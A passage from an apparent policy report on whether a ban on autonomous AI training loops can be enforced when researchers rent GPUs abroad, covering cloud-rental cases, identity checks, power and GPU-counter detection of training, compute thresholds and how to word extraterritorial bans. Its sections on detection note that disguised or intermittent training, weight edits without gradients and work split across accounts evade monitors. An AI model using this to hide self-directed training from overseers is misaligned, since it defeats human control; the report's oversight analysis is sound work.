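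| Singapore | probably, though many local firms keep their chips elsewhere | apparently, if the researcher is truthful | the provider would know who pays; the police might act on a tip |
| Indonesia | probably | no ban known | little evidence beyond the provider's own records |
| Thailand and Brazil | likely, but with little public evidence | no ban known | little evidence beyond the provider's own records |
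| Norway | probably | no ban known | the provider would know who pays; a small customer would be unlikely to appear in company filings |

In every row of the table, the provider may know who is paying but not that the training is autonomous. The researcher's home government would need both facts to enforce its ban.

### Chinese companies as a real-world test

Chinese companies, which have rented chips abroad on a large scale since 2023, are the closest real example of offshore rental. Even their subsidiaries in Singapore, the UAE or Malaysia needed a license to buy chips, as Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement pause has limits* (2026) explains, but renting seemed to be allowed. BIS (2026) also said that its May 2026 guidance did not require data centers acting in good faith to stop using advanced chips.

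The comparison with a home ban is imperfect. US law barred these companies from buying chips but not from doing the research, and their own government did not oppose it, so they could sign contracts openly. A researcher defying a home ban would face a government that wanted to stop the work. However, the researcher might need only eight chips instead of thousands and, without Chinese ties, would not trigger the American restrictions that these companies faced.

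The largest documented rental is ByteDance's plan to use about 36,000 B200s in Malaysia, which the Wall Street Journal reported in 2026. According to Tom's Hardware, Nvidia makes the chips, Aivres builds them into 500 server racks with 72 GPUs each, and Aolani owns and operates the cluster that ByteDance rents. The hardware costs about $2.5 billion, or $69,000 per GPU including the surrounding equipment.

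Aolani had already been renting H100s to ByteDance in Malaysia, on a smaller scale, since February 2025. The Decoder reported that ByteDance wanted the new cluster for research and development outside China and to serve its customers worldwide. Aolani said that its customers do not own the chips or have any claim to them, a distinction that mattered while renting still seemed lawful.

Nvidia had no objection to the arrangement. A spokesman said that the export rules allowed companies to build and operate clouds outside controlled countries "by design". Tom's Hardware wrote that BIS also accepted the arrangement at the time. Initial payments had reportedly gone through, but it was unclear who was funding the expansion. In October 2026 Aolani signed letters of intent for up to 500 MW of capacity in Malaysia, on top of about 80 MW it had committed to that year, according to Xinhua's *Singapore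 firm plans for up to 500MW AI data center capacity* (2026).

A month later, the new US rule made the arrangement much less secure. Even if each B200 counted as only one H100, 36,000 of them would be 48 times the license threshold. BIS now also claims that the 2023 controls already covered some rentals. According to Holland & Knight, BIS considers a chip to have been "for" a Chinese company if that company was the main remote user, with more than half of the data center's computing power. If ByteDance was going to use most of Aolani's cluster, BIS could argue that the chips needed a license from the beginning.

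Nvidia had earlier told its cloud partners to limit Chinese customers to 49 percent of new business, according to a Financial Times report cited by The Vanguard USA. The figure is just below BIS's dividing line, although a share of new business is different from a share of computing power.

This case is useful for assessing a home ban mainly because the rental was so ordinary. ByteDance found a willing provider, tested the arrangement on older chips and then ordered many more. The case offers little evidence about whether a provider would knowingly serve someone whose own government had forbidden the work. Nvidia and Aolani could both argue that everyone was complying with the law, but a provider renting to a barred researcher could argue this only about the law where its chips were.

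ByteDance also gained access to more than 2,000 Nvidia B200 chips in Norway through the British cloud company Nscale. Morales (2026), in *China's ByteDance gained access to over 2,000 Nvidia B200 chips*, reports that Nscale signed the contract with Spring (SG), a ByteDance subsidiary in Singapore. The chips, the provider, the customer and the customer's parent were therefore in four different countries.

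Spring, which ByteDance owns, accounted for 73 percent of Nscale's revenue in 2025. When Nscale applied to sell shares in the United States, its filings did not directly mention ByteDance, and a supporting document identified Spring only as a significant customer. Readers had to know who owned Spring to understand the arrangement, and a check on beneficial owners or parent companies is supposed to provide that information.

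The connection became public because Nscale wanted to raise money from American investors, and its largest customer was too important to leave out of the filing. A private company would not have had to file, and a customer renting eight GPUs would have been too small to mention. More than 2,000 B200s is above the American threshold, so if ByteDance still has access to all of them, the data center will need a license by February 17, 2027, to continue.

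**Megaspeed.** The third case is a dispute about where the chips went as well as who used them. Megaspeed began as a spinoff from a Chinese gaming business and became the largest buyer of Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia. It imported at least $4.6 billion worth of Nvidia hardware between 2023 and November 2025, according to Bloomberg figures in The Straits Times' *Megaspeed on US blacklist*. At the price per GPU of ByteDance's Malaysian cluster, that sum would buy about 66,000 chips. The number could be considerably higher if Megaspeed bought many older, cheaper models.

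Swiftdata, a Singaporean company, owned Megaspeed, which owned the Malaysian subsidiary Speedmatrix. Eastern Eye's *US blacklists Megaspeed at centre of Nvidia scandal*, citing the Financial Times, reports that Apex Enterprise Solutions, a Singaporean subsidiary of the Chinese company Alibaba, financed Megaspeed through Speedmatrix, which pledged its business as collateral. Financing a data center does not prove that Alibaba used the chips in it, and is even weaker evidence that anyone moved them to China.

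US officials opened an investigation in 2024. Qazinform's *U.S. blacklists Nvidia-linked Megaspeed* (2026) reports that officials asked Nvidia in May 2025 for its records of sales to Megaspeed, and that Nvidia put the company on an internal "no sell" list the following month. BIS blacklisted Megaspeed, Swiftdata, Apex and four related companies in November 2026. Suppliers now need a license to send these companies any item subject to US export controls, and BIS will normally refuse one.

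BIS cited a "significant risk" that the companies could divert advanced computing products to unauthorized users. Its notice did not name the products or the intended recipients, according to The Straits Times' *Three Malaysia-based entities among seven in S-E Asia on US trade blacklist*. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing and has hired an American law firm to review its compliance and count its GPUs. Alibaba says Apex never diverted restricted chips and plans to challenge the listing. In mid-November, Malaysia's trade minister said he had received no evidence of data center tenants re-exporting chips in violation of US rules, according to CNA's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules*.

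Experts also disagree about how much the blacklisting covers. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, noted that the listing lacks a footnote BIS often uses to cover foreign-made products containing American technology. BIS replied that exporting any advanced AI chip to Megaspeed is now unlawful, wherever it was made, according to Gulf News' *Megaspeed hit with US trade ban*.

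The investigation had taken about two years by then, even though Megaspeed was one of Nvidia's largest customers in the region and US officials could ask Nvidia for its sales records. Those records would do little to help find a researcher who rented eight GPUs, because they identify the company that bought the chips. The cloud provider or reseller would have the researcher's name, and another government would usually need that company's cooperation, or the host country's, to get it.

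## Can a cloud provider recognize a small or intermittent training loop?

A cloud provider that takes the right measurements can usually recognize that a customer is training a model, but it has no reliable way to tell whether a person or an AI system is directing the training. KYC checks don't fill this gap, because they identify the customer, and a home-country ban depends on what the customer's software does.

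The two US measures rely mostly on the customer's identity, but Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer warns that "knowing your customer may no longer be enough" and that operators may need to find out how customers use their computing capacity.

### How well do identity checks work?

No public study appears to have tested identity checks at cloud providers. The closest evidence comes from company-formation agents, which set up companies for clients, sometimes within hours and for a few hundred dollars. Many of these companies are shells, which do no real business but can hold a bank account or sign a contract. The Financial Action Task Force, which sets international standards against money laundering, wants investigators to be able to trace every shell company to its beneficial owner.

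The political scientists Michael Findley, Daniel Nielson and Jason Sharman tested the agents by posing as customers. *Does Changing the Rules Change Behaviour?* (Findley, Gullo and colleagues, 2022) describes two rounds of the experiment. In the first, in 2010 and 2011, the researchers found 3,773 agents through Google searches and approached them by email 7,146 times, posing as 21 fictitious consultants. Each consultant wanted a company for ordinary reasons, such as lower taxes and confidentiality, and asked what it would cost and which identity documents the agent needed. The researchers randomly varied the consultant's nationality and other details so that some customers looked riskier. They wrote again if an agent didn't reply within about a week, and approached each agent a second time at least three months later.

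An agent passed the test by asking for an authenticated copy of an official photo ID, usually a passport. An agent that accepted an ordinary copy partly passed. According to EGAP's *The Truth Behind Anonymous Shell Companies*, a summary from a network of political scientists, 48 percent of replies did not ask for proper identification, including the 22 percent that asked for no identity documents.

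These percentages exclude the roughly three-fifths of approaches that got no reply. Some agents may have stayed silent out of caution, and others because they never serve foreign clients. Of all 7,146 approaches, 616, or about 9 percent, produced an offer of a company without any identification, so a customer would have had to approach 11 or 12 agents on average to get one such offer. This figure is more useful for judging a ban, because a customer needs only one willing seller.

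Sellers in rich countries were less likely to require identification than those in tax havens. It took an average of about 10 approaches to find a noncompliant seller in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, and more than 25 in offshore financial centers. American agents seldom replied, but 274 of the 660 that did were willing to form a company without identification. In *Anonymous shell companies*, Allred, Findley and colleagues analyzed data from 1,639 firms in 176 countries and also found that those in the OECD were less compliant than those in developing countries. An American cloud reseller may therefore check its customers no more carefully than a Malaysian one.

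The second round, in 2020 and 2021, found no improvement. Ten percent of more than 5,400 approaches led to an offer without identification, and the share that received fully compliant replies fell from 9.7 to 5.6 percent. The researchers used a different list of agents, so this is weak evidence that compliance declined. But many countries had tightened their ownership laws between the rounds, and compliance should have visibly improved if agents were following those laws.

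Findley and colleagues also compared agents' behavior in the first round with the strictness of each jurisdiction's written rules. Agents behaved better where the rules were stricter, but strictness accounted for only about 17 percent of the variation between jurisdictions. Agents also treated risky and ordinary customers much alike. That is a bad sign for the 2024 proposal, which would let each provider base its checks on its own assessment of risk.

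### Shell companies and resellers

A cloud provider that checks a corporate customer relies partly on earlier checks by others. If a formation agent never asked who was behind the company, the company's registration documents can be genuine and still not lead to the owner. Public registers of beneficial owners don't necessarily solve this. Findley and colleagues point out that the British register required owners to declare themselves but did not require proof, and that one entry listed the owner as Jesus Christ, resident in "Heaven".

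Some companies also use nominees, who lend their names as directors or shareholders. *Signatures for Sale* (Nielson and Sharman, 2022) examines how customers abuse nominee services to conceal the real owner. A provider could follow the 2024 proposal exactly, record the name of everyone who claimed to own at least 25 percent of a company, and still have the wrong people on file. The 2026 rule has the same weakness, because the records it requires can't be more accurate than the ownership information they're based on.

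Cloud resellers, like formation agents, lose a sale if they turn a customer away, and many are small. The Bureau of Industry and Security based its proposal partly on the concern that foreign resellers "might not track identity". A formation agent can finish its work in a day, but a reseller serves the customer throughout the rental and accumulates payment records and log-in addresses. If the customer pays by card, a bank has usually made its own identity check.

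The audit also measured what agents asked for by email, which may differ from what they would have required before completing a sale. For these reasons, the 22 and 48 percent figures are poor estimates of how often cloud resellers fail to identify customers. The audit is better evidence that practice can remain very uneven for a decade under written KYC rules.

Better identity checks would mainly help against renters who hide who they are, and not against a researcher who has moved abroad legally.

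### What can a provider observe without reading customer data?

Every provider knows how many GPUs a customer rents, of what type and for how long, because it bills for them. It can usually also measure electricity use and the volume, timing and destination of network traffic. Providers that control the software underneath the customer's can read counters on the GPU that show its temperature, how much memory it is using and how busy it is. Providers can collect all of this information without opening the customer's files.

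A provider can calculate the maximum amount of training from the rental bill, because eight H100s can perform only a limited number of operations in a month. But the bill would be the same whether the chips spent the month training a model, answering customers' questions or simulating the weather.

Power use gives a better clue because training repeats a regular cycle. In each step, the GPUs process a batch of data, calculate how to change the weights and update them. When many GPUs train one model, they also stop to exchange results, so power rises and falls together across all the chips, often about once a second. A model that serves the public receives requests at irregular times, so its power use is less regular.

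Cloud companies have seen this difference in their own data centers. *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles* (2026) cites a study that found training left only about 3 percent of the power supply unused at its peaks, because all the servers peaked together. Inference (running a finished model to answer queries) left about 21 percent unused.

Total electricity use is a poor measure of how much training took place. *Empirical Measurements of AI Training Power Demand on a GPU-Accelerated Node* (2024) reports that one GPU server drew a median of 7.9 kilowatts while training a Llama language model, compared with a maximum of 8.4 in a stress test. In another experiment with an image classifier, processing 4,096 images at a time instead of 512 raised average power by a kilowatt but cut total energy use to a quarter. Two customers could therefore do similar training but use very different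 amounts of electricity.

### How accurately can these signals identify training?

Researchers have tested three places to measure, and the results for small jobs are best when the measurement is closest to the chip.

In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) recorded nine GPU counters once a second during 1,404 runs on nine types of Nvidia GPU. The runs included training, inference, scientific simulations, cryptocurrency mining and video processing. They then trained a classifier to tell from these recordings whether a run was training.

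On 30-second recordings, the classifier was right 98.2 percent of the time, recognizing 98.9 percent of training and wrongly labeling 3.1 percent of other work as training. Accuracy was almost the same on five-second recordings. When the researchers left one type of GPU out of the training data and then tested the classifier on that type, it was more than 99 percent accurate.

A training loop that stops between experiments is still recognizable while it runs, because a five-minute experiment is long enough for ten 30-second recordings. The test machines had at most eight GPUs, which is also the size of many small loops. However, the tests left out some common cloud work, including models that serve many users at once and ordinary business data processing. The result also assumes that the customer cannot tamper with the counters.

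In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a current probe around the power cables of one H200 GPU and measured the current 10 million times a second. They made 930 five-second recordings of 17 language models and 25 kinds of non-AI work. Their classifier distinguished training, inference and non-AI work with 97 percent accuracy, including on models absent from its training data.

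The models had between 4 billion and 21 billion parameters, similar in size to those in published fine-tuning loops. The training included LoRA, a low-compute form of fine-tuning that trains a small number of added weights and leaves the rest unchanged. The weight update was the easiest part to recognize because the GPU spends it mostly moving data, which produces a distinctive pattern. But all the recordings came from a single GPU, and a regulator would have to install and protect a probe on every GPU it wanted to monitor.

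*Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) describes a program that looks for the rhythm of one large training run in a data center's total power use. In simulations, the program detected at least 96 percent of undisguised runs, with a false alarm in 1 percent of five-minute periods. A meter that takes two readings a second would be fast enough for this.

A building's power meter is much less useful for detecting small training loops. Kimpson and colleagues measured an A100 GPU and found that the training rhythm changed its power use by only a few watts out of about 370. The strong rhythm in larger runs comes from many chips waiting for each other, which doesn't happen on a single GPU.

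The simulation treats small training jobs as part of the background. Its data center has four small training runs and four fine-tuning jobs, together using a tenth of its peak AI power, even when it counts as free of large training runs. That suits a treaty that restricts only large runs. Kimpson and colleagues acknowledge that if a facility is allowed to do some training, the meter alone cannot show which run a signal comes from or how large that run is.

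Combining readings over time helps a building meter detect a long training run much more than an intermittent one. With a false alarm rate of 1 percent per five-minute period, a data center would produce about three false alarms a day. Combining the evidence over a whole day reduced this to three false alarms in 2,000 simulated days. A month-long pretraining run provides plenty of evidence to combine, but a five-minute experiment provides only one period of it.

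In all three studies, training was harder to recognize when the operator disguised it, so the headline accuracies apply to customers who don't try to hide their training.

### Why is autonomy harder to see than training?

An autonomous training loop can look like an ordinary experiment to a cloud provider. Suppose a doctoral student writes a script that tests 700 combinations of settings on a small model, with five minutes for each. In another account, an AI agent invents 700 changes to a training program and tests each for five minutes on the same kind of GPU. The provider would see both accounts train for about two and a half days in five-minute bursts. Only the agent's experiments form an autonomous training loop, because the student chose all 700 combinations in advance.

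The GPU counters respond to the arithmetic, which can be identical in both accounts. None of the three classification studies tried to determine whether a person or an agent ordered the training, and no published method appears to do so from power use or GPU counters.

Network traffic might hint at a training loop. An agent that uses a commercial language model has to contact the model developer's servers between experiments, as in the cycle of thinking and training that *Deep Researcher Agent* describes. A provider could notice these connections even though encryption hides their contents. But a programmer using a coding assistant produces similar traffic, and if the agent's model runs on the rented GPUs, its queries need not leave the data center.

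The provider might then see inference and training alternate on the same machine. This also happens in ordinary research, because people normally test a model after training it. Reinforcement learning, a common training method, also alternates between the two, because the model repeatedly generates answers and then learns from their scores, with no agent choosing the next experiment.

Timing is another weak clue. Researchers scheduled jobs to run overnight long before AI agents existed, so overnight activity alone doesn't indicate an agent. If a job fails at 3 a.m. and corrected code starts running two minutes later, a person probably didn't write the correction, but someone may still have designed the whole experiment and left an assistant to fix errors.

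An autonomous training loop may run the same jobs in the same order as one directed by a person. If an agent proposes each experiment and a researcher considers and approves it, the loop is not autonomous, because a person decides each step. It becomes autonomous if the researcher goes home and lets the agent continue. To tell the difference, an investigator would need the agent's instructions and logs, or testimony from the people involved. The provider would have to read customer data to get the instructions and logs, and even complete logs might not show whether somebody thought about a decision before approving it.

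Some kinds of self-improvement might not look like training. In Fan and colleagues' experiment, a model edited its own weights without calculating gradients. Rahman and Tajdari's classifier learned from conventional training, in which calculating gradients takes about twice as much computing as processing the data, so it might well label the weight-editing session as inference. A loop that only rewrites an agent's scaffolding involves no training to detect.

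### How large are the legal thresholds?

Providers can't observe autonomy directly, so a rule might use the amount of computing as a substitute. But the existing thresholds are far too high to cover most published loops.

An H100 can perform 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers. Multiplying 989 by 16 gives a TPP of 15,824, so the 2026 rule's threshold of 12 million TPP equals about 758 H100s, slightly more than the rounded figure of 750.

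At 40 percent of their peak speed, 758 H100s perform:

758 × 989 × 10^12 × 0.4 × 86,400 seconds ≈ 2.6 × 10^22 FLOP a day

These chips would reach 10^24 FLOP in about 39 days, 10^25 in about 13 months, and 10^26, the interim reporting level that went with the 2024 proposal, in about 10.6 years. A Chinese company could therefore trigger the 2026 rule on the first day it rents them and still stay far below the older reporting level for years.

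The next table compares the main types of loop by how long 758 H100s would take to do the same amount of computing and by how much of the 12 million TPP each loop's own chips would use.

| Loop and chips | FLOP | Time on 758 H100s | Share of 12 million TPP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning a small model, one H100 for 12 hours | 2 × 10^19 | about 1 minute | 0.1% |
| Editing training code, eight H100s for two days | 6 × 10^20 | about half an hour | 1% |
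| Fine-tuning in several rounds, 64 H200s for four weeks | 6 × 10^22 | 2 to 3 days | 8% |
| Pretraining an 8-billion-parameter model, 1,000 H100s for 20 days | 7 × 10^23 | about 4 weeks | 132% |
| Pretraining a frontier successor, 10,000 H100s for four weeks | 10^25 | about 13 months | 1,300% |

Only the two pretraining runs exceed the capacity threshold, and none of the five reaches 10^26 FLOP. All the loops that have run without human direction are in the first three rows.

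### Does the threshold count runs, customers or capacity?

The same training loop can look small or large depending on what a rule counts. Suppose a customer rents a server with eight H100s for two days every week and lets an agent run five-minute experiments that use the whole server.

If the rule counts each experiment as a separate run, the customer's largest run is about 10^18 FLOP. If it counts each two-day session as a run, the largest is about 5.5 × 10^20 FLOP. The customer's total over a year would be about 2.8 × 10^22 FLOP, so the figure for the same usage can vary by a factor of about 30,000 depending on what the rule counts.

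**Counting runs** works best when one company trains one model from beginning to end. An autonomous loop has no obvious unit to count as a run. A regulator could treat the 700 tests by Karpathy's agent as 700 runs or as one project. Training can also stop and resume from a checkpoint weeks later. Regulators would have to define when two periods of training belong to the same run, and to apply that definition, a provider might need to know which files the customer loaded.

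**Counting a customer's total use** avoids this problem because pauses don't reset the total, and the provider already has the necessary billing records. But GPU-hours show only how much computing a customer could have done, so the provider would also need a classifier or the customer's statement to separate training from other work. The total also depends on the period counted. Eight H100s running nonstop perform about 10^23 FLOP in a year, so they would take about a thousand years to reach 10^26.

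**Counting capacity** is the simplest method because the provider can check the number of chips before the rental begins. The 2026 rule counts capacity and, judging by Morrison Foerster's summary, has no minimum duration. A restricted-country company that uses 1,000 H100s for one hour a week would therefore appear to exceed the rule's limit, so running a loop intermittently wouldn't avoid the rule.

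However, capacity is a poor measure of how much training takes place. In one hour, 1,000 H100s perform about 1.4 × 10^21 FLOP, roughly what a single server performs in a few days. In a year, 500 H100s perform about 6 × 10^24 FLOP, enough to pretrain several 8-billion-parameter models, without exceeding 12 million TPP.

All three methods also require someone to identify the machines doing the same work and add up their figures. Customers can split that work among several accounts or sites, and then no single provider's figures show the total.

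### Who else would a lower threshold catch?

A threshold low enough for small loops would apply to many ordinary customers. The table converts possible thresholds for one year's use into H100 time, assuming each H100 runs at 40 percent of peak speed and rents for $3 an hour.

| Threshold for a year's use | H100 time | Cost | Smallest loop type that exceeds it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^26 FLOP | 70 million hours | $210 million | none published |
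| 10^24 FLOP | 700,000 hours | $2.1 million | pretraining a frontier successor |
| 10^22 FLOP | 7,000 hours | $21,000 | fine-tuning in several rounds |
| 10^20 FLOP | 70 hours | $210 | editing training code on eight GPUs |
| 10^19 FLOP | 7 hours | $21 | fine-tuning a small model for 12 hours |

A limit of 10^22 FLOP would affect a university group that kept one H100 busy for ten months of the year, and a limit of 10^20 would affect a student who used one for three days. Businesses would exceed the lower limit by fine-tuning a model on their own documents or, unless the provider could reliably exclude inference, by running a customer-service chatbot.

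Nobody appears to have published a count of these customers, so the number of false alarms is uncertain. The competition that Amazon's agents entered gives some idea of the ratio of such customers to agents. Many of its roughly 4,000 entrants were presumably people improving the same kind of model by hand, and a provider looking only at GPU use would have had little basis for telling the agents apart from them.

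A better training classifier wouldn't solve this problem. Suppose a provider has 10,000 small rentals in a month, of which 3,000 involve training, and 10 of those are autonomous loops. If Rahman and Tajdari's error rates hold for whole rentals, the classifier would flag about 2,970 of the rentals that involve training and about 210 that don't. Roughly one flagged rental in 320 would be an autonomous loop. A perfect classifier would only improve that to one in 300, because nearly all the false alarms are ordinary training that the classifier has identified correctly.

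If each case took an hour to review, the provider would need about 20 full-time reviewers to look for 10 loops. The reviewers would also need information beyond the GPU signals, which are the same for lawful and unlawful training.

The classifier's mistakes would matter more if the provider reacted to every 30-second recording. An error rate of 3.1 percent means almost four false alarms per hour of non-training work, if the errors are evenly spread. A provider could avoid most of these by waiting for repeated detections, but it might then miss very short jobs. Simpler tests would make more mistakes. Rahman and Tajdari chose 286 non-training setups because they might resemble training, and 35 percent of them fell within the normal range for training on a fixed measure of how much arithmetic a chip does for each piece of data it moves.

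Some innocent work also has a regular pattern like that of training. Kimpson and colleagues give the example of batch inference, in which a company runs a finished model on a large set of stored files in regular cycles. Faulty or badly adjusted power equipment can also produce a regular signal.

Rahman and Tajdari note that a regulator looking for secret training might accept more false alarms to avoid missing a run, while a provider would want fewer so that it didn't bother legitimate customers. The provider has especially little reason to investigate small loops. A customer who spends $210 on GPU time brings in too little to pay for much staff time, and will usually be a student or a small business.

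## Does a ban at home still apply when the computers are abroad?

A home ban can apply to training on foreign computers if the legislature writes it that way. A researcher who runs an autonomous training loop in Malaysia from California is still acting in California, so renting abroad may hide the work without making it lawful. It is less certain whether the ban would cover a researcher who has emigrated, and enforcing it against them would usually require another government's help.

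A state can often ban its citizens from doing something abroad, but its police can't search a building or arrest anyone in another country without that country's consent. A researcher in Kuala Lumpur could therefore break their home country's ban for years without facing trial.

### On what grounds can a state regulate conduct?

States base their jurisdiction mainly on territory. They can regulate what anyone does within their borders, including acts that begin there and end somewhere else. Since 1794, for example, US law has forbidden people in the United States to start or finance a military expedition against a country at peace with the US, even though the fighting would take place abroad.

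Some states also claim authority over foreign acts that have substantial effects at home. That claim might apply if somebody trained a model in Malaysia and released it to American customers. The claim would be harder to make if the model never left the Malaysian server.

A second ground for applying a country's law abroad is nationality. In 1932 the US Supreme Court upheld fines of $60,000 against Harry Blackmer, an American oil executive who had moved to France and refused to return to testify in a criminal trial. The court held that he still had duties as a citizen, and the government could collect the money because he had left property in the United States.

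Countries differ in how far they apply their criminal law to their citizens abroad. French criminal law covers the most serious crimes that French citizens commit anywhere. It covers the middle category of offenses, which can carry up to ten years in prison, only if the act is also an offense where it took place. If France put autonomous training in that middle category and added nothing about conduct abroad, a French researcher who did it in Malaysia would probably break no French law.

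Control of a company is a more disputed basis for jurisdiction, because governments tend to object when a parent company's home country gives orders to a subsidiary incorporated on their territory. In June 1982 the Reagan administration barred foreign subsidiaries of American companies from supplying equipment for a Soviet gas pipeline. France and Britain ordered companies on their territory to deliver anyway, and the United States dropped the restrictions that November.

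Finally, a state can attach conditions to goods it exports. Mondaq's *BIS Issues Sweeping Additional Restrictions On Semiconductors And Advanced Computing* explains that US export controls cover goods that originate in or leave from the United States, and foreign products with enough American content, normally at least 25 percent. They also cover some foreign products made with American technology or equipment. According to Mondaq's *The Persistence Of (High Bandwidth) Memory*, these products can be covered even if they contain no American parts and never enter the United States. The 2026 remote-access rule regulates a Malaysian provider with a Chinese customer on this basis. France could hardly do the same, because it supplies much less of the technology in AI chips.

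American law applies to the California employee on two of these grounds, territory and nationality. If China adopted a ban, it could regulate a Chinese parent company because of its nationality, and the staff in Shanghai because they work there. It could regulate a subsidiary in Singapore only by claiming control through the parent.

A French researcher who moves to Malaysia is still a French national, but a Brazilian who moves there after working in Paris for ten years would have no obvious connection left to France. This difference matters because AI laboratories employ many foreigners.

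### The presumption that US statutes apply only at home

American courts presume that a federal statute applies only within the United States unless Congress clearly indicates otherwise. Under the test in *RJR Nabisco v. European Community* (2016), a court first looks for such an indication. If it finds none, it asks what the statute focuses on and whether the relevant conduct took place in the United States.

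The second step could decide the California employee's case. In *Morrison v. National Australia Bank* (2010), investors claimed that deception in Florida had raised the price of shares they bought in Australia. The Supreme Court rejected the claim because the statute focused on the purchase and sale of shares, which had happened in Australia. Likewise, the relevant conduct takes place in Malaysia if a ban focuses on operating the computers, but in California if it focuses on a person's decision to let an AI system train its successor.

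In *WesternGeco v. ION Geophysical* (2018), the same test favored applying American law. A company made parts in the United States and shipped them abroad, where customers assembled them into a system that infringed a patent. The court let the patent's owner recover profits lost abroad because the statute focused on supplying parts from the United States.

Prosecutors could also cite *United States v. Bowman* (1922), which held that some criminal laws, such as those against defrauding the government, apply abroad by their nature. Relying on that for a new ban would be risky, because courts tend to decide in the defendant's favor when a criminal statute remains seriously ambiguous.

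### Three ways to write the ban

Congress or another legislature could avoid much of this uncertainty with a few extra words. Here are three simplified clauses:

1. "No person may carry out autonomous training of a successor model in this country."
2. "No national of this country, and no company organized under its laws, may carry out autonomous training of a successor model anywhere in the world."
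3. "No person in this country may start, direct or knowingly continue autonomous training of a successor model, wherever the computers are."

The table assumes that the home country in each row has adopted the clause.

| Who does the training | "In this country" | Nationals and companies anywhere | Directed from this country |
|---|---|---|---|
| American in California, renting in Malaysia | probably not covered | covered | covered |
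| Foreign citizen in California, renting in Malaysia | probably not covered | not covered personally | covered |
| Chinese company with staff in Shanghai, renting in Malaysia | probably not covered | covered | covered |
| The same company's Singaporean subsidiary, with its own staff there | not covered | not covered | covered only if somebody in China directs the work |
| French citizen who has moved to Malaysia | not covered | covered | not covered |
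| Foreigner abroad, renting chips in the home country | probably covered | not covered | not covered |

The first clause is the simplest and least likely to annoy other governments, but it is poorly suited to cloud computing. A prosecutor could argue that typing the commands in California is part of carrying out the training. The defendant would reply that the training happens where the chips are.

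Only the second clause covers the French emigrant. It also burdens citizens the most, because they could commit a crime by doing work that is legal where they live, possibly alongside foreign colleagues who are free to continue. Some might change nationality. The clause also doesn't cover foreign subsidiaries unless the legislature adds companies that the country's nationals control.

The third clause fits the California case best because it applies wherever the chips are. The word "direct" is hard to apply to an autonomous loop, because no person decides each step and a defendant could argue that the AI system directed the training. The clause therefore also covers starting a loop and knowingly letting it continue. Even then, a court might have to decide whether a manager who approved the budget had started the loop.

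Legislatures can combine the clauses. The American category of "US persons", which the 2024 proposal also uses, is based on both nationality and territory. A ban that applied to US persons would cover the first two rows of the table and an American who had emigrated. It would not cover a foreign researcher who had left the country or a foreign subsidiary that made its own decisions.

### US rules that apply to people abroad

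Some American rules already apply to citizens' work abroad. Section 1753 of the Export Control Reform Act directs the president to control certain activities of US persons wherever they are (Learn Export Compliance, *Update on Restrictions on U.S. Persons Activities Under the Biden Administration*). These activities concern nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, missiles, and certain military-intelligence uses and users (Code of Federal Regulations, *Activities of U.S. and foreign persons subject to the EAR*).

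Section 744.6 of the export regulations prohibits US persons from providing "support" for the activities it lists without a BIS license. eCFR's *Restrictions on specific activities of "U.S. persons"*, in its August 2026 text, defines support to include performing "any contract, service, or employment" that the person knows may assist those activities. An American engineer in Malaysia who trained a model for a chemical weapons program could therefore break the rule even if every chip and line of code came from outside the United States.

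Another part of the section covers work on advanced chip production in China. When BIS introduced it in October 2022, ASML, the Dutch maker of chip-making machines, told its American employees to stop serving customers there. A large employer like ASML had good reason to enforce the rule on its staff, but a researcher working alone has no employer to enforce it. The rule now exempts Americans who work for companies based in the United States or certain allied countries, unless a company from a restricted country owns a majority of the employer.

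Section 744.6 doesn't mention autonomous training. In May 2025, BIS warned that supplying chips or services to a cloud provider that trains models for Chinese companies was a red flag for weapons or military-intelligence use, according to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance*. An American might need a license for some of that work, but this would depend on the customer and the model's likely use, not on whether a person or an AI chose the experiments.

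The outbound investment rule, in force since January 2, 2025, also applies to US persons anywhere. It restricts their investments in companies with ties to China, including Hong Kong and Macau, that develop certain technologies. The U.S. Department of the Treasury's *Outbound Investment Security Rule* (2024) sets these compute thresholds for AI:

- above 10^23 operations, the investor must notify the Treasury within 30 days of completing the deal
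- above 10^25 operations, the investment is illegal
- for a model trained mainly on biological sequence data, the investment is illegal above 10^24

The rule can also cover smaller models if they are for military, surveillance or certain cybersecurity purposes. On the earlier estimates, Amazon's fine-tuning loop used slightly less compute than the lowest threshold, while pretraining an 8-billion-parameter model would exceed it. However, these thresholds determine which investments the rule covers, and it doesn't limit renting chips or training models. An American who founded an AI company in Shanghai might violate the rule, but one who founded a company in Malaysia with no Chinese involvement would not.

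The rule treats a "substantive modification" of someone else's model as development, though it generally exempts fine-tuning for a company's own non-commercial use. A company that sells a fine-tuned version of a very large downloaded model might exceed a threshold with little training of its own, but the rule doesn't directly specify whether the original developer's operations count toward it.

Its treatment of subsidiaries may be a more useful model for a home ban. An American company that holds more than half the votes in a foreign company must take "all reasonable steps" to prevent that company from making a prohibited investment. Officials consider, among other things, whether the parent used its shareholder rights, trained staff and audited its controls. Because the duty falls on the parent, the United States doesn't need the direct authority over subsidiaries that it claimed in 1982.

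The rule also forbids Americans to "knowingly direct" a foreign company's prohibited investment, which includes approving it. The definition covers officers, directors and others with executive responsibilities, who can avoid liability by taking no part in the decision. A ban on training would need a broader definition, because the person who starts a training loop may be an engineer with no executive role.

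The U.S. Department of the Treasury refused to give small investments a general exemption from the rule, saying that even these can bring a young company contacts and credibility. Dechert's *The Outbound Investment Net Widens* (2026) reports that the first penalty under the rule was $200,000, for failing to report an investment of about $92,000. But an investment fund leaves a much clearer paper trail than someone renting eight GPUs.

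The thresholds may soon disappear, because in October 2026 the Treasury proposed to prohibit covered investments in any company with the relevant foreign ties that develops an AI system of any size. It said that "no single measure, benchmark, or threshold" could currently distinguish advanced models, according to Holland & Knight's *No Quantum Of Solace* (2026). "Develop" would include high-level oversight, direction and approval. A home ban with that definition would probably cover a manager who approved a loop's budget, even if an AI system chose every experiment.

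The Treasury must issue final rules by mid-March 2027, according to Mayer Brown's *Treasury Releases Proposed Rule To Implement COINS Act* (2026). The current thresholds stay in force until then, as National Law Review's *Treasury Proposes Expansion of the Outbound Investment Program* (2026) notes.

### Can investigators get the evidence?

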